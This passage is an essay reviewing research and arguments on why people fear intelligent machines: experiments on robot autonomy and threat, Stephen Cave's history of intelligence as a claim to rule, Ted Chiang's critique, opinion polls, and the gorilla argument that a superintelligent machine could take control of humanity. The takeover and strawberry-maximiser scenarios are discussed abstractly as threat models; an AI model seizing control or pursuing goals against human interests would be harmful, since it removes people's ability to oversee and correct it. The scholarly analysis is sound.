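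| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | not varied |
| 2 | 256 | not varied | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | about 0.24 | not significant |
| 4 | 1,451 | about 0.11 | not significant |

For the last two experiments, Pauketat and colleagues reported a different statistic, partial eta squared, which was .01 and .003 for autonomy. This means autonomy accounted for roughly 1% and 0.3% of the variation in people's answers. Even the effect in the first experiment was modest. If we picked at random one person who had read about the autonomous Corion and one who had read about the other version, the first would have about a 58% chance of seeing more harm in AI than the second. If autonomy had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

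Sentience seemed to affect perceived harm in the second experiment, but people who read about the sentient Corion also took it to be far more autonomous (*d* = 1.64), although the text had not mentioned autonomy. In the later experiments, which specified both qualities, sentience made no reliable difference to perceived harm. People in the second experiment may therefore have feared the machine's independence rather than its ability to feel. The researchers also point out that ChatGPT came out between the second and third experiments, which may have changed what people pictured when they read about AI.

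Autonomy did not make people more likely to support banning advanced AI in these experiments. But Corion, a machine with an interest in wind, was hardly menacing, and the questions were about AI in general, so it is a little surprising that Corion had any effect.

In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. Those told the robots were autonomous rated robots in general as a greater threat to human jobs, resources and safety (a "realistic threat" in psychology) and to human distinctiveness (an "identity threat"). They were also more opposed to robotics research.

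A robot that ignores orders is more worrying than a calculator that starts forecasting the weather, which may be why opposition rose here and not in the Corion experiments. But the robots in the video were both autonomous and able to disobey, so the comparison doesn't show which trait bothered people.

### Control, uniqueness and evolved caution

An independent machine might bother people because they can't be sure of stopping it, or because it does something they thought only humans could do. It might also trigger a wariness of other minds that evolved long before machines existed.

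Gray and colleagues explain the evolutionary idea by comparing two mistakes. Mistaking a rock for a cougar does little harm, but the reverse mistake can be fatal. Ancestors who saw too many agents would therefore have tended to outlive those who saw too few. Gray and colleagues doubt that the brain contains a special device for detecting agents, but they accept that people are oversensitive to them.

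This idea may explain why people so readily see intentions in a machine. It is less useful for explaining which machines frighten them, because a cougar is dangerous for its teeth as well as its intentions. Experiments on robots do little to support the idea, because almost any result would fit it.

*Stay back, clever thing!* (Liebold, Ohler and Stein, 2019) examined control and human uniqueness together. Its 125 participants met a virtual reality character that they believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. Their control over the situation and their attitudes to human uniqueness both predicted how threatened they felt, and those who felt more threatened were more averse to the system. These results are correlational, so they don't establish that either factor caused the feeling of threat.

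In two experiments reported in *Head and Heart* (Grundke, 2023), people found a robot that reads thoughts more unsettling than one that reads emotions. Participants read about Ellix, a robot with more than 100 sensors, which could detect what people think in one version and what they feel in another. The two texts were otherwise almost identical. Participants rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, with 335 people, the thought-reading robot averaged 4.01 and the emotion-reading robot 3.37 (*d* = 0.35). A version of Ellix that couldn't read minds averaged 3.50, so reading emotions didn't add to the unease. The second experiment, with 536 people, found nearly the same gap between the thought-reading and emotion-reading robots (*d* = 0.37).

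Grundke and her colleagues attribute the gap to control. In their account, people are used to others noticing their feelings and have learned to hide them, but have had no practice at hiding their thoughts. Concerns about human identity, measured in the first experiment, fit this explanation because they did not differ reliably between the versions of Ellix. If the thought-reader had unsettled people mainly by making humans seem less special, it should have raised those concerns too. But the researchers did not measure how much control people felt they had, and a simple dislike of snooping could have produced the same scores.

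Uniqueness matters more when the machine looks human. In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) showed 311 Americans a mock documentary that included an interview with one of two robots. One was Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes that replicates its engineer, and the other was NAO, which has a human shape but is clearly a robot. Some viewers heard that the new robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, while others heard only that the robots could do these things.

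Among people who saw the android, learning that it outperformed humans raised the realistic threat from 4.33 to 4.88 on a seven-point scale and the identity threat from 3.87 to 4.56. Among those who saw NAO, it made no significant difference to either. In this experiment, outperforming humans made a robot more threatening only when it also looked human. Nijssen, Damen and colleagues (2020) likewise found that human-looking robots seemed more harmful partly because they blurred the line between people and machines.

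Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that viewers may have learned to fear capable androids from films such as *The Terminator* and *Blade Runner*. If they are right, experiments like this one can't explain why such films frighten people, because the films helped produce the results.

Some of the fear is also about malicious people who might use robots as weapons. Ferrari and colleagues describe an earlier study of comments by 900 Japanese respondents who had watched videos of humanlike robots in everyday life. Many worried about human identity and relationships, but many also feared that somebody would use the robots for evil.

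Loss of control seems to best explain why people consider a machine dangerous. Złotowski and colleagues found that realistic threat often explained people's hostility to autonomous robots better than identity threat did. The Ellix results also support this explanation. The Corion experiments are less decisive than they look, because people tend to see self-government as more distinctively human than the capacity to feel pain, which animals such as chickens also have. An autonomous Corion might therefore have threatened people's sense of being special as well as their sense of control.

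### Machines that feel, and machines that fail

Older research seems to contradict the Corion experiments. In *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies* (2012), Kurt Gray and Wegner found that a machine that could apparently feel unsettled people more than one that could plan and act. In a 2020 study by Markus Appel and colleagues, people found a robot with feelings eeriest, followed by one with agency and then one that was simply a tool. From that study's data, Grundke and colleagues calculated a *d* of 1.08 for the difference between the feeling robot and the tool, about four times the effect of autonomy in the first Corion experiment.

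Attitudes toward losing jobs to robots show a similar pattern. Waytz and Norton (2014) argued from six experiments that people are more uncomfortable about losing jobs that require emotion than jobs that require thinking.

These researchers did not all measure the same thing, however. Gray and Wegner asked whether people felt uneasy, unnerved or creeped out, whereas Pauketat and colleagues asked whether AI might do harm. Creepiness and danger can occur separately, as with a creepy waxwork or a car with bad brakes. In *2001*, HAL is most unsettling when it tells the astronaut that it is afraid, although he is already disconnecting it and it can no longer hurt him.

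Describing a robot as having a mind does not reliably make people dislike it. Grundke, Stein and Appel (2023), in *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots*, expected people to dislike a robot with a mind, but to warm to it if they saw a human harm it. They showed people videos of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics, and described it as having or lacking mental abilities. In two experiments, with 559 and 396 people, describing it as having a mind did not produce the expected dislike. According to Grundke's summary, people disliked the robot because it seemed incompetent, and they held its failures against it even though a human had caused them. The experiments measured how much people liked the robot, so they don't show that anyone was afraid of it.

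Reactions also vary from person to person. In two further experiments, with 391 and 617 people, Grundke and colleagues compared a robot that could think and feel with one that could not. The difference in eeriness was larger among people who already disliked robots and smaller among those who enjoyed technology.

### Bigger in the imagination

Experiments by the anthropologist Daniel Fessler and the cognitive scientist Colin Holbrook have found that people picture dangerous opponents as physically larger and stronger. In *Weapons Make the Man (Larger)* (2012), written with Jeffrey Snyder, they showed people photographs of men's hands holding different objects. People judged a man holding a gun to be taller and more muscular than men holding ordinary tools. In a later study, men who were with friends pictured a smaller enemy than men who were alone did.

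Fessler and Holbrook propose that the mind combines everything that affects the outcome of a fight, including weapons and allies, into one picture of the opponent's size and strength. This would explain why a person holding a gun can seem taller, and why an enemy can seem smaller to someone who is with friends.

This fits Armstrong's idea that fear developed in response to large animals and strong rivals. But it weakens his contrast between fearing a body and fearing a mind, because people in these experiments imagined a bigger body when the danger came from something other than the body. If audiences do the same with machines, the huge man Skynet sends after Sarah Connor may partly represent how dangerous Skynet is. That is speculation, since Fessler and Holbrook studied human opponents.

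Neither size nor posture significantly affected how threatening or eerie a robot seemed to the 204 participants in *Power-posing robots*, a study by Stein, Cimander and Appel. The researchers edited photographs of the robot NAO so that it looked either 55 centimetres tall, its real height, or about 160. They also posed it either confidently, for example with its hands on its hips, or hunched with its head lowered. They warn against reading too much into photographs, and expect that people would feel quite differently in a room with an adult-sized robot.

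The confident pose raised NAO's competence score from 3.31 to 4.17 on a seven-point scale, a large effect, but people found the robot no more threatening.

### Clever or strong

The competence result matters because autonomy is different from intelligence, so the experiments on autonomy provide little evidence about whether people fear a clever machine. Corion had the same job in every version, and the versions differed only in whether it decided for itself when to work and on what.

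Some readers may have taken autonomy as a sign of intelligence, assuming that an assistant that chose its own reading was also smarter. Those who read about the autonomous Corion rated it as having much more of a mind (*d* = 1.47), on a scale that included both analytical thinking and feelings.

Grundke came closer to testing intelligence itself. She had people solve word-matching problems alongside a machine and gave them rigged feedback about which of the two had contributed more. In the first version, 104 people worked over Zoom on problems from an intelligence test with a NAO robot that Grundke secretly operated. In the second, 589 people worked with a simulated AI that had no body. People felt their status was threatened when told the machine had done better. But those who felt more threatened were also more willing to interact with it, and the best predictor of that willingness was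 how useful they thought it was. This threat to status is evidently different from the threat of a hostile machine like Skynet.

No published experiment appears to have varied a machine's intelligence and physical strength independently and measured how threatening people found it. Yogeeswaran and colleagues combined weightlifting with chess, and they called for a study to separate mental from physical superiority. Dufour (2016) varied the strength and gender of robots in an experiment with 121 people, but asked how suitable the robots were for light and heavy car repair jobs.

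A proper test would compare four robots, covering each combination of strong or weak and clever or dull, with the same aims and the same obedience to humans. Without such a test, Armstrong's belief that people fear armour more readily than intelligence remains a guess, and so does the opposite belief. The researchers would have to tell participants that all four robots obey, because participants might otherwise assume that the clever ones would not take orders for long, much as people have often assumed that the cleverest humans should be in charge.

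## Intelligence as a claim to rule

Western writers have argued since ancient Greece that the more intelligent may rule the less intelligent. Stephen Cave, a philosopher who directs a Cambridge research centre on AI, thinks this idea explains much of the fear of clever machines, because people who have absorbed it will expect a machine more intelligent than they are to rule them. *Intelligence* (Cave, 2017) sets out the argument for general readers, and *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) covers the history in more detail.

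Cave asks what people have used the idea of intelligence for, rather than what intelligence is. He calls intelligence a "thick" concept, a philosopher's term for one that both describes and judges. Calling someone intelligent describes how they think, but it usually also suggests that they deserve something, such as a school place or a government post.

### From Aristotle to empire

Plato proposed in the *Republic* that philosophers should be kings. This was a radical idea, because Athens had tried giving power to male citizens whether or not they were clever, and elsewhere power went to old families or to whoever was strongest. Plato's pupil Aristotle used a similar idea to defend the existing order. He argued in the *Politics* that some people are fit from birth to rule and others to obey, and that reason marks out the rulers. He thought educated men had the most reason, and that women,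 manual workers and animals had less and were better off with a master.

Aristotle also ranked thinking above physical strength. Near the start of the *Politics*, he writes that whoever can foresee things with the mind is a master by nature, and whoever can carry out the plan with the body is a slave by nature. On this view, even great physical strength gives a slave no claim to rule. Someone who thinks this way would see an intelligent machine as a rival for power, but a merely strong one as a tool.

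Aristotle's theory of natural slavery justified power that masters already had. Most slaves in Athens were there because somebody had captured or bought them or their parents, not because anyone had found them worse at reasoning. Aristotle himself admitted that nature often fails to give slaves the bodies and souls his theory required.

In his first essay, Cave wrote that the idea of intelligence as a claim to rule runs through Western thought "like a red thread". He qualified this in his later paper, writing that the idea lost most of its influence for a long time. Christian Europe valued piety above cleverness, and kings said their thrones came from God or from their fathers.

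Cave dates the idea's return to the seventeenth century and gives two main political reasons. Republicans who wanted to end hereditary rule needed another way to choose who should govern, and Thomas Jefferson later wrote of a "natural aristocracy" of virtue and talents. Meanwhile, Europeans who were seizing land and enslaving people overseas needed to justify it. They sorted humanity into races, ranked the races largely by supposed mental ability, and concluded that the lowest were unfit to govern themselves. The conquerors also pointed to the ships and guns that had made their conquests possible as proof of their superior minds. Cave cites the Victorian clergyman Frederic Farrar, who excused the destruction of the Tasmanians by claiming that such peoples had added nothing to the world's knowledge or arts.

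### Intelligence tests and eugenics

In The Good Robot's interview *The Mythology of AI with Stephen Cave*, Cave adds that philosophers such as Locke and Kant mostly discussed reason as something everybody has, though some people use it more than others. Intelligence, however, comes in degrees. He links the move from reason to intelligence with Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859), which showed how much small inherited differences could matter. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton applied this idea to the mind in *Hereditary Genius* (1869), arguing that mental ability is inherited and determines success in life. Galton also coined "eugenics" for the project of improving the human stock, and thought that less able people should have fewer children.

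The French psychologist Alfred Binet designed the first test resembling a modern IQ test in 1905 to find children who needed special education. American psychologists who belonged to the eugenics movement then adapted it to rank everybody. Lewis Terman of Stanford published his revision in 1916 and predicted that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". During the First World War, these psychologists persuaded the US Army to test 1.75 million recruits. Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results in a 1923 book that put "Nordic" people at the top and Black Americans at the bottom.

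Brigham later admitted that his racial analysis was baseless, but by then his work had helped bring about much stricter immigration laws. Authorities in Europe and America also forcibly sterilised many people they judged unfit, about 20,000 in California alone. Ranking by test continued in milder forms, such as the 11-Plus, which Cave sat. The exam sorted English children at age 11 into those bound for university, skilled trades and low-status manual work.

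Cave claims that the word "intelligence" had acquired political associations by 1955. He takes no position on whether intelligence tests measure something real, and says that this history doesn't discredit the whole science of testing. That year, the computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues used the name "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a summer workshop, though they could have called the field automata studies or cybernetics. Cave thinks the name caught on partly because intelligence was by then the fashionable basis for deciding who should run things. McCarthy later said he chose it to keep clear of cybernetics, so that he wouldn't have to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. They could both be right, since Cave is explaining why the name caught on rather than why McCarthy picked it.

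The old ranking of mind over body may also have influenced how researchers define their goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) examines definitions of AGI and finds that one influential framework leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, although they seem no harder to measure than mental ones. The paper calls this a choice about what is valuable, not a technical matter.

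Cave also criticises a 2014 article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, which stated that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Even Galton thought that great achievements also took zeal and hard work. Cave argues that the article's statement is false unless "intelligence" covers every human talent. Legg and Hutter's broad definition comes close to covering them all.

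### Martians and Robots

Cave's best literary example is H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), in which Martians land in southern England and start killing people. Before describing the attack, the narrator asks readers not to judge the Martians too harshly, saying that European settlers had wiped out the Tasmanians within fifty years. Wells later recalled that his brother Frank had suggested the story on a walk, perhaps after they had talked about Tasmania. Descendants of the Tasmanians still live there, though Wells shared the common belief of his time that none were left.

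The Martians in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* are little more than huge heads with tentacles, and Earth's gravity is so strong for them that they can hardly drag themselves along. They kill with walking machines and a heat ray. Wells's readers lived in the largest empire in the world, and many of them believed that their superior minds entitled them to it. If minds are ranked this way, those readers come below the Martians, whose weapons let them take England without claiming any right to it.

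Wells's Martians lose in the end, though, despite their intelligence. They have no resistance to bacteria, the least intelligent living things in the book, and die of infection.

In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the threat comes from workers made to serve people. The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. Domin, who runs the robot factory, says he wanted to turn all of humanity into an aristocracy served by mechanical slaves. When the Robots revolt, they declare that they are stronger and more intelligent than people, and that people are parasites. They spare only one man, the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do. In the Czech text, a Robot called Damon later tells him that anyone who wants to be like people has to kill and rule, and recommends reading history.

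If the play is about a slave revolt, it fits Cave's account only in part. The Robots have adopted their masters' argument that the superior should rule, as Cave would expect. But a slave revolt doesn't require clever slaves. American slaveholders insisted that the people they enslaved were mentally inferior, yet they were terrified of revolts because slaves had good reason to rebel and, in many places, the numbers to do it. The Robots also have the numbers to rebel.

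Wells's novel is about a superior being that arrives from outside, while Čapek's play is about servants who rebel. Stories about AI often combine the two, with a machine that starts as a servant and becomes the superior.

### A devil in their own image

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang explains the fear by looking at technology companies rather than Aristotle and empire. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) discusses an example from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, in which an AI built to pick strawberries keeps redesigning itself to pick more and ends up destroying civilisation to cover the planet in strawberry fields. Chiang thinks this sounds plausible to technologists because they know organisations that already behave this way. The strawberry picker grows exponentially and destroys its competitors regardless of the damage, which he says is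 what every technology start-up would like to do.

Chiang used to find it odd that these imaginary machines could solve problems beyond any human but could not consider whether their plan was a good idea. He calls this ability insight. He argues that corporations lack it too, because the market doesn't reward the people who run them for using any insight they may have. He concludes that Silicon Valley has "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He thinks the fears are probably sincere but do not reflect a real threat.

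Chiang explains the threat from a machine that has no interest in ruling, which Cave's history does not. A ruler in Aristotle's sense wants subjects, and Colossus fits that description because it demands obedience from the whole world. The strawberry-picking AI would take the land but has no use for subjects, so it looks more like a company clearing a site than an empire governing a colony.

Chiang's explanation fits the history of the idea poorly, though, because Wiener and Good were writing in the 1960s, long before the companies he has in mind existed. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander points out in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that the modern version came mainly from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and that the technology industry took an interest later. Chiang himself notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook,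 is fairly complacent about AI, which is awkward for the theory because Facebook's motto was "Move fast and break things".

Alexander also objects to the method, saying that anybody could find resemblances between any theory and the people who hold it. He jokes that physicists believe in black holes because superstar physicists suck up all the money in a university. More seriously, he notes that many Hollywood celebrities warn about global warming, but nobody should conclude that it is a projection of Hollywood's own sins.

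The comparison with companies could make the fear more reasonable. Companies consist of people who know what other people value, and Chiang thinks they pursue growth regardless. If he is right, a powerful system could know what people value and still not act on it. His stronger argument is that nobody has defined superintelligence well, so it might just as easily be a helpful genie, or a mathematician proving theorems too abstract for anyone to follow. Anyone who expects a superintelligent machine to be ruthless has to explain why it would be.

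### Who is most afraid

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, argued in a 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, that talk of AI as a threat to human existence distracts from the discrimination that existing software may already be making worse. In a passage that Boing Boing reprints, she wrote that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator".

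Cave's explanation is that if a group has justified its position for centuries by claiming superior intelligence, a more intelligent machine forces it either to hand over that position or to give up the belief that intelligence entitles anyone to rule. People outside the group may worry less, because others who claim to be superior already dominate them. The Computer History Museum's *Panic and Privilege* more bluntly describes the men raising the alarm as having always been "the smartest one on the block".

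Crawford was probably right about who was loudest, but that doesn't show who was most afraid. Cave cites research by Sarah-Jane Leslie and colleagues, who found that academic fields that prize raw brilliance, including computer science, have fewer women and African Americans. If most people in a field are white men, most of those who warn of the threat will be too, and so will most of those who dismiss the warnings.

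Opinion polls give a partial test of whether privileged men are more afraid than other people. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults what effect they expected AI to have on society over the next 20 years. Pew's *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (2026) gives the results by race, and its *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) gives them by sex. The polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future development. In its *Survey* (2025), YouGov asked 1,128 citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes of extinction from a list.

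| Group | Expect a negative effect on society | Pessimistic about AI's future | Chose robots or AI as a likely cause of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 36% | 39% | 16% |
| Women | 43% | 43% | 17% |
| White | 43% | 44% with a degree, 43% without | 16% |
| Black | 35% | 33% | 17% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 36% | 20% |
| Asian | 24% (English speakers only) | 36% | not reported |

The figures by sex go against the hypothesis. Women were more negative than men in the first two polls and in other surveys. In late 2023, Beatrice Magistro, Sophie Borwein and their colleagues asked about 3,000 Americans and Canadians whether the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. On a scale from 1 to 10, women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to ScienceBlog. Their analysis suggests that part of the gap comes from women's greater caution about risk in general and part from differences in how exposed women's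 and men's jobs are to AI, according to Caltech. In Britain, a 2026 King's College London survey found that 44% of women disagreed that AI is positive for humanity, compared with 39% of the public as a whole, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*.

The results by race fit the hypothesis better, since white Americans were more negative than the other groups in both of the larger polls. But having a degree made almost no difference to white Americans' views, although education is the privilege most closely tied to a claim of intelligence.

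Those two polls cover everything people dislike about AI, including lost jobs and fake videos, so the extinction question is closer to what Crawford and Cave had in mind. Men and women gave similar answers, and white people were no more likely than others to choose AI. People in households earning over $100,000 chose it more often than those earning under $50,000 (21% against 15%), as the hypothesis predicts, but the groups were small enough that the gap could be due to chance. None of these polls gives separate results for rich white men.

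The fear is also too common to belong mainly to an elite. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. Working in technology also seems to make little difference, though Chiang's theory might suggest that it should. In a YouGov survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of Americans overall.

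Comparing countries raises a different problem for Cave. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of American adults in 2025 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. This is weak support for an explanation based on Western history, because Korea had a similar doctrine. It chose officials by written examination for more than nine hundred years, and candidates had to study the works of the Chinese philosopher Mencius, who taught that those who work with their minds govern those who work with their strength. His contemporary Aristotle also ranked mind above muscle. If that doctrine alone made people dread clever machines, South Koreans should be among the most worried. The poll asked about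 daily life and not about takeover, so it can't settle the matter, but something besides the doctrine must affect how people feel about AI.

### The right to rule and the power to rule

Even if Cave is right about where the fear comes from, the fear could still be justified. Judging a belief false because of how people came to hold it is the genetic fallacy. Cave mostly avoids it. He says the history makes the fear "easier to understand", although he ends the 2017 essay by calling natural stupidity a greater risk than artificial intelligence. Chiang goes further and says the fears reflect no real threat, which his comparison with companies can't establish.

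The right to rule is also different from the power to rule. Aristotle, Galton and the colonial writers argued that intelligent people ought to rule. Armstrong and Yudkowsky argue that a more intelligent machine could take control, and neither thinks this would make its rule legitimate. Someone who rejects Aristotle's defence of slavery might still lose to such a machine, just as the English in Wells's novel lose to the Martians without accepting that the Martians have a right to rule them.

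Knowing where a belief came from can still be a reason to hold it less firmly. If people raised on these ideas would fear clever machines whether or not the machines were dangerous, it is poor evidence of danger that many people find it obvious. The case for the danger has to rest on arguments that would persuade someone without that upbringing.

Cave's history also casts doubt on using the European empires as evidence that the more intelligent side wins. The belief that Europeans were more intelligent came largely from the conquerors, who wanted to justify their conquests. Their victories also owed a great deal to weapons, local allies and, in the Americas, smallpox. A better test would compare two sides whose difference in intelligence nobody seriously disputes, such as humans and other animals.

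## The argument from human dominance over other animals

A large male gorilla weighs about twice as much as a man and could easily kill an unarmed one. But whether gorillas survive depends mainly on what people do, not on the gorillas' strength. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, poaching and forest clearance had cut the number of mountain gorillas to about 250 by 1981. After governments and conservation groups stepped up protection, the number passed 600.

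Bostrom begins *Superintelligence* with this comparison, writing that humans owe their dominant position to abilities that other animals' brains lack. He argues that the fate of humans would depend on a superintelligent machine, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named this the "gorilla problem", according to Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell points out that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, with bad results for gorillas. He asks whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines.

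In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Gorillas are stronger than humans.
2. Humans are more intelligent than gorillas.
3. The fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas.
4. Humans have this power over gorillas because they are more intelligent.
5. A superintelligent machine would be more intelligent than humans.
6. The fate of humans would therefore depend more on the machine than on humans.

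Hardly anyone disputes the facts about gorillas, and the machine in step 5 is superintelligent by definition. People disagree about whether intelligence explains human dominance, and whether it would let machines dominate humans in the same way. The conclusion is also milder than it may sound, because the Virunga gorillas depend on people and are doing better than they were in 1981.

### Muscle and brain

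People have credited chimpanzees with "super strength" since the 1920s, when a researcher reported that they were stronger than college football players. O'Neill, Umberger and colleagues (2017) reviewed the earlier tests in *Chimpanzee super strength and human skeletal muscle evolution* and concluded that chimpanzees outperform humans by a factor of only about 1.5. They also measured chimpanzee muscle directly and found that it produced about 1.35 times as much force and power as human muscle of similar size, according to UMass Amherst's *Chimpanzee 'Super Strength' and What it Might Mean in Human Muscle Evolution*. *Exceptional Evolutionary Divergence of Human Muscle and Brain Metabolomes* describes a test that found a larger gap. When 42 humans, five chimpanzees and six macaques pulled adjustable weights, the humans were weaker by a factor of almost two.

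Apes may have more fast muscle fibres than humans, rather than better fibres. In *A Comparison of the Force‐Velocity Relationship of Bonobo and Human Muscle Fibers*, Degens, Bobbert and Scholz (2025) compared 49 fibres from a bonobo that had died of heart failure with 85 from young men. The two sets produced similar power for their volume.

The difference in brains is larger. A human brain is roughly 1,350 cubic centimetres in volume, a gorilla's about 500 and a chimpanzee's about 400. Size alone is a poor guide to intelligence, though, since an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's. In 2014, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted the neurons in an elephant's brain and found only about a third as many in the cerebral cortex as a human has.

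Neanderthals are a harder case, because they were close relatives of modern humans and had larger brains. In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the Harvard anthropologist notes that primates with larger brains are usually better at solving problems. The people who spread across Eurasia and replaced the Neanderthals may therefore have been less capable as individuals. Henrich thinks they may have won because they lived in larger, better connected populations, and possibly because they had bows and arrows, though he says nobody knows for sure.

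### Modern brains and little power

Fossils from Morocco show that people with brains about as large as today's lived some 300,000 years ago. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and steam engines became widespread only in the last 250 years or so. In *Better without AI*, David Chapman, a writer who trained as an AI researcher, uses this gap to argue against the argument from human dominance. He writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that technologies that gave them much power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago.

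Chapman overstates this. As Boyd, Richerson and Henrich describe in *The cultural niche* (2011), people had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and no other land vertebrate has ever spread so widely. Still, humans had large brains for a very long time before that and achieved little with them. Chapman's point about the Industrial Revolution is better supported, since human power grew far too fast in that period for better brains to be the reason.

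Boyd and his co-authors think the main reason for human success is culture, meaning the knowledge and skills that people learn from each other. They accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning, understanding causes and working out what others are thinking. But they argue that this intelligence isn't enough to explain human success, because nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one difficult place.

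In one thought experiment, a person arrives on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November. The Inuit of the region made parkas from caribou skins, which had to be taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed with sinew thread, using needles so fine that they made holes narrower than the thread. They built snow houses, heated them with stone lamps that burned seal fat, and caught seals by waiting motionless at breathing holes in the dark. The newcomer would need to work out nearly all of this in time to avoid freezing to death.

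Sir John Franklin's two ships became trapped in ice off King William Island in 1846, with a large library and three years' food on board. Everyone died, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years and the name of the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903 and survived, having learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals. Franklin also had over a hundred men to feed in a region where people lived in small groups, so a lack of local knowledge may not have been the only reason his expedition died.

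The Burke and Wills expedition is a clearer example, because only a few men were involved at the end. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* describes how the expedition left Melbourne in 1860 with 27 camels. Robert O'Hara Burke, William John Wills and John King crossed the continent and got back to their depot at Cooper Creek in April 1861, about nine hours after the men waiting there had left. They then ate nardoo, a clover-like plant that the local Yandruwandha people also ate. The Yandruwandha prepared it carefully to remove an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills ate it raw, developed beri-beri, a disease caused by lack of that vitamin, and died of malnutrition. King found the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party came.

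Groups can lose knowledge as well. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older people among the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. The survivors remembered that their people used to have kayaks, fishing spears, and bows and arrows, but for about 40 years they could not work out how to make them. In about 1862, migrants from Baffin Island arrived with these tools. The Polar Inuit took them up again at once, and their population then grew.

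Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, makes the same point by comparing two imaginary people in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022). Alice is a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob is an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from intelligence, but very little of that intelligence is his own.

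These cases show that knowledge can matter more than intelligence, but not that intelligence is unimportant. Franklin's sailors and the Netsilik were equally intelligent, so comparing them shows only what knowledge adds. A chimpanzee raised among the Netsilik would have had plenty of teachers and still wouldn't have learned to sew a parka.

### Apes and two-year-olds

In a 2007 study in *Science*, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues investigated what apes lack by giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts is larger or choosing the right tool. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze, understanding a pointing finger or copying a demonstrated solution.

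| Group | Correct on physical tests | Correct on social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | about 35% |
| Orangutans | 59% | about 35% |

Herrmann and colleagues found that children were no better than chimpanzees at dealing with objects, but about twice as good at dealing with people. They concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, and that these skills let them develop the rest of their abilities.

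The comparison is weakened by the fact that humans ran all the tests, since children understand human pointing more easily than apes do, and the children also had a parent in the room. The children were also very young, and adults are far better than any ape at reasoning about physical causes. The study can't show how much of that later gain comes from a maturing brain and how much from years of being taught. Still, the results suggest that if one ability set humans on the path to dominance, it was probably not raw problem-solving.

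### Culture needs a clever animal

Defenders of the argument can accept nearly all of this, because learning from others is something a brain does. To follow a demonstration, a learner has to work out what the demonstrator is trying to achieve, and someone has to invent the improvements that others copy.

Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, tested how individual reasoning and groups contribute to innovation, using a computer experiment in which people and learning programs produced virtual artefacts. Human reasoning played an important part in the innovations. But groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time, and they did best when they were large and only partly connected. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* also gives individual intelligence a key role in cultural evolution,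 but holds that weak intelligence, applied by many people over generations, can outdo any single genius.

Culture may also need a minimum level of ability to get started. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* finds that social learning takes hold reliably only among agents of intermediate capacity. Agents that know too little have nothing worth copying, and highly capable ones hardly need to copy. Such a minimum would help explain why other animals have at most simple traditions.

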